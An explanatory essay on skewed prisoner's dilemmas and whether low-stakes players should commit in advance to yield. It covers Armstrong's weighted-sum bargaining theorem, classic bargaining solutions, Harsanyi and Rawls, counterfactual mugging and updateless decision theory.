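# Committing in advance to yield in lopsided prisoner's dilemmas

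## The problem: a prisoner's dilemma in which one side has far more at stake

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. Textbook versions usually give the two players identical payoffs, but the dilemma doesn't require this. In a skewed prisoner's dilemma, the outcome matters much more to one player than to the other. Two people who expect to play such games, and can't tell which of them will have more to lose, could agree beforehand that whoever has less at stake will give way, an option the even game usually lacks. Whether it is rational to make that commitment, and then to keep it, is a question for decision theory and game theory.

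The game dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the prison story to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same terms. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges.

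Game theorists call silence cooperation (C) and confession defection (D), and they label the four possible payoffs:

- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each player when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player T instead of R if the other player cooperates, and P instead of S if the other player defects. Defection strictly dominates cooperation because it gives a higher payoff in either case. Two players who reason this way each get P, when they could each have had R by cooperating.

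This argument still holds when one player has a fortune at stake and the other has pocket change. The players' values for T, R, P and S can differ greatly in size and even be in different currencies. As long as each player's own four values are in the right order, defection dominates for both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, none of the conditions compares one player's payoffs with the other's.

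People can easily misjudge such a game by bringing sympathy into it. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that the prison story encourages this mistake. Most people would feel some sympathy for an accomplice who spent three years in jail because of them. A person who feels enough sympathy doesn't prefer defecting alone to cooperating together, and so isn't playing a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the prison sentences are. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that the entries in a payoff table should already include everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate, and that most textbooks get this right. Yudkowsky agreed about the entries but complained that students who hear the prison story still think in terms of years and dollars.

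To solve this, he chose an opponent nobody could sympathize with, a paperclip maximizer that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the substance that cures it also makes paperclips. Humanity and the maximizer can produce it together, but each has one chance to defect by seizing an extra share, which destroys some of the supply. If both cooperate, 2 billion people live and the maximizer gains 2 paperclips. If only the humans defect, 3 billion live and the maximizer gains nothing. If only the maximizer defects, it gains 3 paperclips and nobody lives. If both defect, 1 billion live and the maximizer gains 1 paperclip. This is the two sides' only encounter, and the maximizer feels neither pleasure nor pain.

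In this game, defecting against a cooperator looks decent, since cooperating would sacrifice a billion people for 2 paperclips. But the usual dilemma remains, because both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. (When a reader took the essay as a case for defecting, Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't said he would defect.) The payoffs are also symmetric, though they look wildly lopsided to a human reader, because each side gets 3, 2, 1 or 0 units of the only thing it values. Comparing this game with a second one helps define what it means for one such player to have "more at stake" than the other.

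### Lives, cents and paperclips

In November 2010 a contributor to an online discussion of decision theory added that second game. A malevolent but truthful being abducts a human and a paperclip maximizer and makes them play once, for losses instead of gains. Without telling them, it has also abducted another human and another maximizer, who play elsewhere for different stakes. The table shows what each side loses. Billions of people may die in the lives game, while the human has only small change to lose in the cents game.

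| Choices | Lives game: human side loses | Lives game: maximizer loses | Cents game: human loses | Cents game: maximizer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 billion lives | 2 paperclips | 2 cents | 100 paperclips |
| Both defect | 3 billion lives | 4 paperclips | 4 cents | 200 paperclips |
| Only the human defects | nothing | 8 paperclips | nothing | 400 paperclips |
| Only the maximizer defects | 5 billion lives | nothing | 8 cents | nothing |

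(The original tables add torture for the humans in the lives game and small random changes to the maximizer's goals in the cents game. These get worse in step with the other losses, so the arithmetic below leaves them out.)

Each of the two games is a prisoner's dilemma for both players. The 2010 scenario also assumes that the players are capable of what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. Caspar Oesterheld describes this as the idea that a player facing a sufficiently similar opponent should cooperate, because doing so makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. Such players avoid mutual defection and cooperate in both games, but the scenario is meant to show that they could do better still.

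If everyone cooperates in both games, the humans lose 2 billion lives and 2 cents, and the maximizers lose 102 paperclips. If everyone defects, the humans lose 3 billion lives and 4 cents, and the maximizers lose 204 paperclips. Both sides do better if, in each game, the side with little to lose cooperates and the other defects. In the lives game, the human defects, no one dies, and the maximizer loses 8 paperclips. In the cents game, the maximizer defects and loses no paperclips, and the human loses 8 cents. Compared with mutual cooperation in both games, the humans save 2 billion lives for an extra 6 cents, and the maximizers lose 8 paperclips instead of 102.

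Each side prefers the exchange according to its own values. The humans compare lives with cents, and the maximizers compare one quantity of paperclips with another, so this calculation doesn't require anyone to decide how many paperclips a life is worth.

The human who pays the 8 cents is not the human who plays the lives game, though, so the trade benefits "the humans" only because both of them care about the same billions of lives. The same is true of the two maximizers. Neither pair knows that the other pair exists, so nobody can offer the trade. The contributor who devised the scenario left open how players could reach the better result. One commenter suggested that a second game might not need to take place, and that it might be enough for the players to know that a coin had decided which side the dilemma would favour.

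### A coin toss and some numbers

In this example, two players play a single game. A fair coin decides which of them is the high-stakes player, who has more to gain or lose, and which is the low-stakes player. The payoffs are gains, and each player cares only about their own.

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes player | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Low-stakes player | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

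Before the coin lands, each player has an even chance of either role. If both will defect, each can expect half of 20 plus half of 1, or 10.5. If both will cooperate, each can expect half of 60 plus half of 3, or 31.5. If both follow the yielding rule, cooperating when they hold the low stakes and defecting when they hold the high stakes, each gets 100 half the time and 0 the other half, for an expected payoff of 50.

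Judged ex ante, before anyone knows which game or role they will have, the yielding rule is much better for both players than mutual cooperation. But once the roles are known, the low-stakes player has to yield, which means cooperating while expecting the high-stakes player to defect. A player who yields gets 0, whereas defecting would have brought 1 and mutual cooperation would have brought 3.

The problem might hardly arise among ordinary people. A commenter in the 2010 discussion said that humans seem to have a built-in solution. In the commenter's example, someone with ten cents at stake would let a stranger win if the stranger's life, or ten billion dollars, depended on it, and would expect the same in return. By yielding instead of defecting against a defector, the low-stakes player gives up 1 and raises the other's payoff from 20 to 100. A person who cared about the other's payoff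 one eightieth as much as their own would be indifferent, and anyone who cared slightly more would yield without needing a theory. The question therefore has to be posed for players like the paperclip maximizer. If neither player cares about the other at all, yielding has to benefit the player who yields in some other way.

### How much skew yielding needs

A difference in stakes is not enough by itself to make yielding worthwhile. Take a game in which the low-stakes player's payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the high-stakes player's are the same numbers multiplied by some k greater than 1. If the low-stakes player yields, the two payoffs add up to 4k + 0. If both cooperate, they add up to 3k + 3. The total from yielding is larger only when

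4k > 3k + 3, that is, when k > 3.

If one player's stakes are twice the other's, both should cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives a total of 9 and yielding gives 8. At three times the stakes, both options give 12. At four times, yielding gives 16 and mutual cooperation gives 15. If a fair coin assigns the roles, each player's expected payoff is half the total, so before the toss both should prefer mutual cooperation when the ratio of stakes is below three and yielding when it is above three.

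In general, yielding produces a higher combined payoff than mutual cooperation when the high-stakes player gains more by moving from R to T than the low-stakes player loses by moving from R to S. If the high-stakes player's payoffs are k times the low-stakes player's, this happens when k exceeds (R − S)/(T − R), where R, S and T are the low-stakes player's payoffs. In the coin-toss example, the high-stakes payoffs aren't an exact multiple of the low-stakes ones, but yielding still raises the total because the high-stakes player gains 40 and the low-stakes player loses 3.

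When k is 1 and the stakes are even, the condition becomes T + S > 2R, which many treatments of the prisoner's dilemma rule out, some by definition. The reverse condition, 2R > T + S, means that mutual cooperation gives each player more than an equal split of the proceeds of one-sided defection, as *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) explains. But *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) points to everyday cases where this reverse condition fails. If two rival firms both advertise, their campaigns cancel out and the money is wasted, whereas a firm that advertises alone can take most of the market. In such cases, one-sided defection can produce a larger total than mutual cooperation even though neither firm has more at stake than the other.

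Players who meet repeatedly can benefit from such a game by taking turns. In computer simulations for *How individuals learn to take turns*, a lone cooperator received −300. When a lone defector received 100, the simulated players settled into cooperating at the same time. When the lone defector's payoff rose to 500, they learned to alternate, with one defecting while the other cooperated, for an average of 100 each per round. The yielding rule also has one player give way to the other, but there may never be a next round in which they swap roles. The reason to yield must instead come from the chance that the player could have held the other role.

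*Pure and Utilitarian Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Kuhn and Moresi 1995) distinguishes pure from impure dilemmas. A dilemma is pure when mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative, including strategies in which each player randomizes independently, makes one player better off without making the other worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dilemma is pure if the product of the two players' gains from moving from R to T is no larger than the product of their losses from moving from R to S. In the coin-toss example, the products are 40 × 1 = 40 and 60 × 3 = 180, so the dilemma is pure by a wide margin.

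Raising the stakes on one side doesn't change this, because multiplying one player's payoffs by k multiplies both products by k. A shared lottery inside the game wouldn't help either. Suppose a random device chooses which player defects alone, with odds that give the high-stakes player an average of 60, the same as mutual cooperation. The low-stakes player then averages 1.6, less than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. So once the roles are fixed, no arrangement is better for both players than mutual cooperation, however lopsided the stakes. The improvement from 31.5 to 50 exists only for players who don't yet know which role they will have.

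### The question and four answers to it

The participants in the 2010 discussion called the high-stakes player "disadvantaged" and the low-stakes player "advantaged". One commenter wrote that a player benefits from precommitting to "submit to a disadvantaged player in future skewed prisoner's dilemmas", provided the other player has made a matching commitment, because neither yet knows which kinds of dilemma are coming. Precommitting means binding oneself to a rule before learning which game one will play. Is the commenter right? And should a player that ends up with the low stakes yield if it made the commitment, or if it never did?

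One answer is that players who don't yet know which games they will play should agree on a joint rule that each expects to profit from. A theorem by Stuart Armstrong bears on the form such a rule should take. A second answer requires no agreement. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving its present information, and it yields because it would have chosen a policy of yielding. Others think both answers fail once play begins, because a player who already knows that it has the low stakes, in a game it will play once, gains nothing by yielding and should defect. One participant in the discussion would have defected in both the lives game and the cents game, and thought less of anyone who sincerely wouldn't. A fourth answer allows yielding only between players who will keep meeting, so that whoever yields today may have the favour returned.

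## The case for agreeing before the game is known

*The true prisoner's dilemma with skewed payoff matrix*, which introduced the lives and cents games, credits the mathematician Stuart Armstrong with an idea for how players could reach the better result. They would agree on how to weigh each other's gains before learning which game they will play, then apply the same weights to whatever game they get. As long as promises are binding, the argument for doing this relies only on each player's own expected payoff.

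### An aircraft carrier for one of two players

In Armstrong's bargaining game, two players must agree on an outcome, or neither gets anything. They can take €2 each, or one can take €3 and the other €1. The remaining option gives one of them an aircraft carrier, complete with jets and crew, and the other nothing. Both know that one of them will be offered the carrier, but not which one. Suppose the chances are even.

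If the players wait until they know who has the offer, the player without it has no reason to give up a few euros so that the other can have a carrier. They might compromise on a lottery. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining rule, explained below, the player with the offer gets the carrier about half the time. The rest of the time, that player gets €1 and the other gets €3. Before the offer is made, each player therefore has about a one-in-four chance of getting a carrier, plus an average of about €1.

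They could instead agree in advance that whoever gets the offer keeps the aircraft carrier. Each would then have a 50% chance of getting the carrier, and neither would get any euros. Anyone who values a carrier at more than a few euros should prefer this.

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, gives a domestic example. Alice cares a lot about how she and Bob decorate their home, and Bob cares a lot about what they eat. If they bargain over the relationship as a whole, they give their preferences fixed relative weights and maximize the weighted sum each time, so Alice gets her way with the decorating and Bob gets his way with the food. If they bargained over each question separately, each would give up some of what they care about most in exchange for something they barely notice.

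### Armstrong's great game and its two results

In what Armstrong calls a "great game", the players are about to play one of several games and know only the probability of each, pⱼ for game j. A rule for the great game specifies the outcome the players will choose in each game. The chosen outcome in game j gives aⱼ to player 1 and bⱼ to player 2. Before the game is drawn, player 1's expected payoff is a = Σpⱼaⱼ and player 2's is b = Σpⱼbⱼ.

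Armstrong's rule is to pick a positive number μ once and then, in every game, choose the outcome with the highest U₁ + μU₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the two players' payoffs. The weight μ works like an exchange rate between their utilities, so if μ is 2, one unit for player 2 counts as much as two units for player 1.

His first result is that this rule is Pareto-optimal for the great game as a whole. The proof is short:

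1. Suppose some other rule, with outcomes (cⱼ, dⱼ), gave expected payoffs c and d that were at least as good for both players and better for one of them.
2. Since μ is positive, c + μd would be greater than a + μb.
3. But in each game the players chose the outcome with the highest score, so aⱼ + μbⱼ is at least as large as cⱼ + μdⱼ.
4. Multiplying each of these inequalities by pⱼ and adding them up shows that a + μb is at least as large as c + μd. This contradicts step 2, so no such rule exists.

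The converse is more surprising. Every Pareto-optimal rule for the great game has this form, for some μ:

1. Plot each available rule as a point, with player 1's expected payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis. Because the players can also use lotteries, these points form a convex set, which means that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set.
2. A Pareto-optimal rule lies on the upper right edge, since otherwise the players could move up or to the right. Through any point on the edge of a convex set, one can draw a straight line that has the whole set on one side.
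3. All the points on that line have the same value of U₁ + μU₂ for some μ, and no point in the set has a higher value. (A vertical line corresponds to a μ of zero and a horizontal line to an infinite μ. In those cases only one player's payoffs count.)
4. Now suppose that in some game k the rule passed over an outcome with a higher score. The players could switch to that outcome in game k and change nothing else. Their expected score would rise by pₖ times the difference, which would put the new rule beyond the line. Since nothing lies beyond the line, the original rule must already have the highest score in every game that can come up.

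Two players who use different exchange rates between their payoffs in different games therefore miss out on possible gains, even if each outcome looks sensible by itself.

Armstrong hadn't found these results in the literature, though he hadn't searched it thoroughly. Myerson (1981) had proved a closely related result in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. He showed that a rule for collective choice must be utilitarian, in the sense of maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, if it is Pareto-optimal and meets a linearity condition. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) explains a version of that condition as consistency over time. If an arbitrator plans for each possible bargaining problem before knowing which will arise, the expected result of following those plans must match what the arbitrator would choose when treating all the possible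 problems as one.

### Which weights lead to yielding

In the coin-toss example, the high-stakes player's payoffs are 100, 60, 20 and 0, and the low-stakes player's are 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the coin gives player 1 the high stakes, mutual cooperation scores 60 + 3μ and yielding by player 2 scores 100, so yielding is better when μ is less than 40/3. If the coin gives player 2 the high stakes, mutual cooperation scores 3 + 60μ and yielding by player 1 scores 100μ, so yielding is better when μ is greater than 3/40. The players should therefore follow the yielding rule for any μ between 0.075 and about 13.3.

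The table shows what happens for every positive μ. The last column gives the expected payoffs before the toss, with player 1's first.

| Weight μ | Player 1 has the high stakes | Player 2 has the high stakes | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/60 | Player 2 yields | Only player 1 defects | 52 and 0 |
| 1/60 to 3/40 | Player 2 yields | Both cooperate | 51.5 and 30 |
| 3/40 to 40/3 | Player 2 yields | Player 1 yields | 50 and 50 |
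| 40/3 to 60 | Both cooperate | Player 1 yields | 30 and 51.5 |
| Above 60 | Only player 2 defects | Player 1 yields | 0 and 52 |

No row has both players cooperating in both cases. Mutual cooperation requires μ to be between 40/3 and 60 when player 1 has the high stakes, and between 1/60 and 3/40 when player 2 does. No μ is in both ranges, so by Armstrong's converse the players can do better, as the 50 and 50 in the middle row show.

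All five rows are Pareto-optimal, but a player could reasonably refuse two of them. With no agreement, both players defect and each expects 10.5. In the top row, player 2 expects nothing, because player 1's payoffs are weighted so heavily that player 2 must yield however the coin lands. The reverse holds in the bottom row, where player 1 expects nothing. Choosing a positive μ guarantees a Pareto-optimal agreement, but not that both players gain from signing it.

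The middle range is wide, since its upper end is about 178 times its lower end. Two players could disagree badly about the right μ and still both recommend yielding. In general, suppose that player i would gain gᵢ by moving from R to T as the high-stakes player and would lose lᵢ by moving from R to S as the low-stakes player. Then some μ ranks yielding above mutual cooperation in both roles exactly when

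g₁ × g₂ > l₁ × l₂.

In the coin-toss example, the condition compares 40 × 40 with 3 × 3. Changing the units of one player's utility would multiply both sides by the same number, so the players can check the condition without comparing their utilities.

The requirement on μ can be quite loose, as in the lives and cents games. Compared with mutual cooperation, yielding gives up 6 paperclips and gains 2 billion lives in the first game, and gives up 6 cents and gains 100 paperclips in the second. Yielding therefore gives a higher weighted sum in both games as long as a paperclip counts for more than 0.06 cents and less than about 333 million lives.

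### Why the usual bargaining solutions miss this

Economists already had well-known rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. The most famous, from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' gains. Each player's gain is measured against what that player would get if negotiations failed. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of Nash's axioms and arrived at a solution that gives both players the same fraction of the largest gain each could have hoped for.

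Suppose the players in the coin-toss example wait for the coin and then bargain, knowing that if they fail to agree they will both defect and get 20 and 1. Mutual cooperation gives them 60 and 3, which are gains of 40 and 2. The product of these gains is 80, and shifting the outcome in favour of either player makes it smaller, so mutual cooperation is Nash's solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution favours the high-stakes player slightly more by including a small chance of yielding, and gives about 63.5 and 2.7. Averaged over the two roles, each player gets 31.5 from Nash's solution, 33.1 from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and 50 from the yielding rule.

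Part of the reason is that the low-stakes player can walk away. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that any negotiator can bring about disagreement alone, so cooperative theories of negotiation look for agreements that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. Yielding would leave the low-stakes player worse off than disagreement. Someone who already knows they have the low stakes won't accept this in a single game, and no fair formula for splitting the gains will change that.

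The other reason is that both solutions ignore the size of the stakes. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate a tariff. If each side's payoff changes at a constant rate with the tariff, Nash's solution puts the tariff halfway between the extremes, even if the tariff becomes twice as important to the Union. Similarly, if the high-stakes player's payoffs are k times 4, 3, 1 and 0, Nash's solution is mutual cooperation whether k is 4 or 4 million.

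Nash had a good reason for this. He assumed that a player's utilities show only how that player ranks outcomes and lotteries, and multiplying them all by ten doesn't change those rankings, so within a single game there is no fact about who has more at stake. Marcus Pivato adds in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that if a group added up the utilities people declared, members could manipulate the result by declaring bigger numbers. But players who look ahead to several games can each compare what they would gain in one role with what they would lose in the other.

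The carrier example shows the waste in plain numbers. Price the ship, absurdly, at €301. When player 1 has the offer, each euro that player 2 gives up in the lottery brings player 1 another €100. When player 2 has the offer, the rate is reversed. Under either solution, the player without the offer ends up with about €1.50 on average. Both players would gladly promise to give up that €1.50 in return for about €150 when the offer is theirs. (Armstrong thought Nash's solution did better here than Kalai and Smorodinsky's. With these payoffs, they are worth €76.0 and €76.1 to each player beforehand, and keeping the ship is worth €150.50.)

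One reader objected that this doesn't reveal a flaw in either solution, because which bargain is best depends on what the bargainers know. That seems right. If the players in the coin-toss example apply either solution to the great game as a whole before the toss, they get 50 each, because the situation is symmetric and no rule gives both of them more. They go wrong only if they bargain game by game after the toss.

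Peitler also gives a separate argument against splitting things in each game. If an arbitrator has to give an indivisible object to one of two people, both solutions recommend tossing a coin. But an arbitrator who follows the standard axioms for choice under risk values the toss at the average of the two direct awards, so the toss can't be better than both of them. Peitler notes that the American Arbitration Association claims not to "split the baby" and says that it decides clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. The objection that a toss is fairer than a direct award has less force in the carrier game, because an even chance has already decided who gets the offer. A second lottery over the ship wouldn't make the players' prospects any more equal, and it would lower each player's expected share by a quarter of a carrier.

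Relative utilitarianism, a solution from the same literature, does better. It rescales each player's utility so that disagreement counts as 0 and the best available outcome as 1, and then maximizes the sum. Baris showed in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) that, unlike the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, this one is efficient ex ante when the players face a lottery over future bargaining problems. In a skewed dilemma, though, the players have to rescale once for the whole lottery. If they rescaled again after the toss, the low-stakes player's best possible gain would count as much as the high-stakes player's, and they would return to mutual cooperation.

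### Where the theorem stops

Armstrong extends his result from one draw to a series of games, provided the games are independent. Two games with €10 at stake in each meet this condition if the players value small sums in proportion to their size. But if the prize in one game is a left shoe and the prize in the next is the matching right shoe, a player who won the first will care much more about the second. The players then can't measure what they want by adding up their scores from each game, and would have to plan for the two games together.

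Ties are a smaller problem. If two people who value a euro equally are dividing €10 and μ is 1, every division has the same score. In the coin-toss example, a μ of exactly 40/3 makes yielding and mutual cooperation equally good when player 1 has the high stakes. The players need to agree on a tie-breaker in advance, but any tie-breaker is Pareto-optimal if μ is positive.

The proof also uses one set of probabilities for both players, so the argument weakens if they disagree about which games are likely. The players must still choose μ, which Armstrong admits is an ordinary one-off bargain.

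Most importantly, the theorem is about which rules are worth agreeing to. It assumes that players will keep their agreements, as cooperative game theory usually does, so it doesn't show why a player who has learned that it has the low stakes, and now thinks keeping the bargain is foolish, should keep it anyway.

### Harsanyi's observer and Rawls's veil

The idea of choosing rules before knowing whom they will favour is older than any of these papers; the economist John Harsanyi used it in 1955 to defend utilitarianism. He assumed that every member of a society, and the society as a whole, chooses between lotteries by maximizing expected utility. He also assumed that the society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. He proved that the society's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

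Harsanyi's result looks much like Armstrong's, but it assumes more. It requires the group itself to have consistent preferences about risk, an assumption critics dispute. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a society might reasonably prefer tossing a coin for a prize to giving it to one person. Armstrong's result doesn't require a group preference. Each player wants a high expected payoff, and the weighted sum follows because the players don't want to waste anything.

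Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. This observer would want the highest average utility. The players in the coin-toss example do the same arithmetic when they take half the total payoff, but they don't have to be impartial, because they really do have an even chance of either role and keep their own tastes in both. A paperclip maximizer, for example, only has to count the paperclips it expects in each role, without imagining being human.

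Harsanyi's two theorems share a weakness with Armstrong's. Mongin and Pivato (2018) stress that neither extends well from the von Neumann-Morgenstern framework, in which the probabilities are given, to Leonard Savage's, in which each person forms their own. They consider this a challenge to any use of the theorems, because economists treat Savage's framework as standard. A fair coin avoids the problem because both players know the odds.

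The philosopher John Rawls made this kind of choice famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His parties choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and aims in life. Rawls argued that they would arrange inequalities to benefit the worst-off rather than maximize the average. The veil also hides the odds, so the parties have no grounds for assuming that they are equally likely to be anyone. They are also choosing once, for life, and some of the possible results are intolerable. Rawls added that nobody should agree to principles they couldn't keep if things turned out badly for them.

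Rawls meant this rule for the basic institutions of a society, and it isn't clear that he would have applied it to a single game. If the players in the coin-toss example chose the outcome with the best worst payoff, they would both cooperate, because the low-stakes player then gets 3 instead of 0. A stricter egalitarian rule would give both players the same gain over mutual defection. With lotteries, the high-stakes player could get about 22.6 and the low-stakes player about 3.6. Before the toss, each player would expect 13.1, barely more than with no agreement and far less than 50.

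Rawls's reasons for caution don't fit this case well. The players know the odds, and the one who yields loses only 3 compared with mutual cooperation, while the other player gains 40. His reasons would apply better if the players didn't know how often they would end up on each side, or if yielding could ruin them.

### What early information destroys

If the best bargain is available only to people who don't know their roles, then learning those roles too soon can hurt everyone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point about markets in 1971, and it is now called the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose two farmers have fields on opposite banks of a river that will flood one side. Before they know which side, both would like to agree to share the surviving harvest. If a reliable forecaster names the side before they sign, the farmer on the dry bank will refuse. The forecast saves no crops, because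 neither farmer can move a field, and it prevents the insurance they both wanted.

In the coin-toss example, announcing the roles before the players sign has the same effect. The low-stakes player will no longer agree to yield. The announcement reduces each player's expected payoff from 50 to 31.5 if the two can still make a binding agreement to cooperate, and to 10.5 if they can't.

The comparison with insurance is imperfect because insurance narrows the gap between good and bad luck, while the yielding rule widens it, giving a player 100 or 0 instead of 60 or 3. The rule is more like a bet with very good odds. The added risk doesn't matter if the payoffs are utilities, which already include each player's attitude to risk, but it would if they were euros. Two players who valued money by its square root would still prefer the yielding rule, with an expected utility of 5 against 4.74. If they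 valued it by its cube root, they would be cautious enough to prefer mutual cooperation, by 2.68 to 2.32.

The agreement can collapse even if only one player learns how the coin will land. Suppose player 1 finds out privately, and player 2 knows that player 1 has found out. Player 1 will sign only if player 1 is going to have the high stakes. Player 2 can work this out, so if player 1 is willing to sign, player 2 knows that player 2 would be the one to yield, and refuses.

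## The case for yielding without an earlier commitment

An agreement to yield works when the players sign it before the toss. In the 2010 scenario, the human and the paperclip maximizer couldn't sign one because they started out in the game with the stakes already set. Some decision theorists think the low-stakes player should yield even then, because it would have agreed to yield if asked before the stakes were set.

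### Paying for a coin that has already landed

The usual argument for this view starts from a puzzle in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tells someone that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given the person $10,000, but only if they would have paid the $100 on tails. The person had never heard of the offer before the toss and won't meet Omega again.

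Paying now brings nothing in return, but before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), compared with zero for refusing. Someone who knew about the offer in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing. Nesov ruled this out by having Omega toss the coin before the person learns of the offer. He also specified that the coin lands the same way in almost all parallel worlds, so the person can't justify paying on the grounds that a copy in another world collects the prize.

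Readers disagreed about the answer. One argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when the time comes. Another replied that the coin had already fallen, so the chances were no longer equal and paying couldn't improve them. A third offered an everyday version, in which a sweepstakes company has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Two readers thought you would owe Bob $100, and one of them pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend who may do you other favours, and nothing in the story makes the prize depend on your willingness to repay him, so people can feel they owe Bob the money without accepting that they should pay Omega.

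The main decision theories also disagree, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, the person should refuse. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice is evidence for, but gives the same answer because the person already knows the coin came up tails. Under updateless decision theory, the person should pay.

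A symmetric version of the puzzle makes paying look better. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who take the other outcome into account always end up $9,900 ahead, while those who ignore it get nothing. But someone who expects to act the same way in both cases can take paying as evidence that they will get the prize, so this version doesn't really test the updateless view. It is also more favorable to the person who pays than the skewed dilemma is to the player who yields, who gets 0 and no prize.

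### Wei Dai's updateless theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory. He described a decision-maker as a program whose input contains everything it remembers and perceives, and whose output is its choice. The program has access to its own source code and compares the possible outputs by working out what would follow from each.

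Some of these consequences are unusual, because anything that runs S on the same input must get the same output, wherever and whenever it runs. A different program that is logically equivalent to S must also get that output. A predictor's forecast of what S will do therefore depends on S's output, even if the forecast was made yesterday. The choice of another player who reasons in the same way may depend on it too.

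In the simplest case, S makes its choice in four steps:

1. It starts with a list of programs that might describe the world, a probability for each, and a measure of how good each possible run would be.
2. It finds every place where one of these programs depends on what S returns for input X.
3. For each possible output, it estimates how all the programs would run.
4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility across the whole list, using the original probabilities.

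S keeps a program on the list even if X shows that S is in a different one. It can ignore only the programs that don't depend on its output for X, since they run the same way whatever it chooses.

Wei Dai applied this to counterfactual mugging, with heads and tails swapped. An AI starts with $100. On heads, Omega asks for the $100, and on tails it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. If the AI's policy is to pay, it ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it has $100 either way. Paying is $4,950 better, the same figure as in Nesov's version. Even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, a policy of paying is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of getting $10,000 on tails by more than one percentage point, because it loses only $100 on heads.

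Wei Dai included an example to show that an "updateless" agent still uses evidence, despite the name. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores points for accuracy. Its best policy is to give the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, just as an ordinary reasoner would. Each answer affects the score only in the runs where the AI gives that answer, so the AI can consider those runs alone without lowering its score. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the AI's answer on heads also affects how much it gets on tails.

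Wei Dai acknowledged that the theory had large gaps. The agent needs a way to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, including what another program will return. He left this to a "mathematical intuition" module that nobody knew how to build. This gap is serious for a player in a skewed dilemma, who has to judge how much the other side's choice depends on their own.

In the comments he tried out a simpler rule, that an AI should do what its creator would want. The creator imagines a table listing the best output for every input the AI might receive, and the AI looks up its answer. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. An AI that follows this rule pays Omega. But suppose two people each build an AI for a single prisoner's dilemma, and neither AI can see the other's code. If the creators would defect themselves, they would also want their AIs to defect.

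The coin-toss example shows that "do what you would have wanted to commit to" doesn't always lead to yielding. A player whose partner will follow the yielding rule in any case does best by always defecting. That player gets 100 with the high stakes and 1 with the low stakes, for an average of 50.5 instead of 50. A player should want to commit to yielding only if its partner's policy depends in some way on its own.

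### The low-stakes player's position

The low-stakes player in a skewed dilemma is in much the same position as the person Omega asks for $100. The table compares the two, assuming that both players would defect without the yielding rule.

| | Counterfactual mugging | Coin-toss example |
|---|---|---|
| Given up in the world as it is | $100 | 1 |
| Gained if the coin had fallen the other way | $10,000 | 80 |
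| Value of the policy before the toss | $4,950 | 39.5 |
| Who has to respond to the policy | Omega | The other player, holding the low stakes |

The first commenter on *The true prisoner's dilemma with skewed payoff matrix* noticed the resemblance and would consider letting the alien win the cents game in exchange for winning the lives game, even if only one of the games ever took place. A later commenter claimed that when two updateless agents meet, the low-stakes player should yield if it started out thinking it was about equally likely to be on either side, "even if only one dilemma is 'in fact' ever run". It needs no earlier commitment because it can work out "on the fly" what it would have wanted to commit to.

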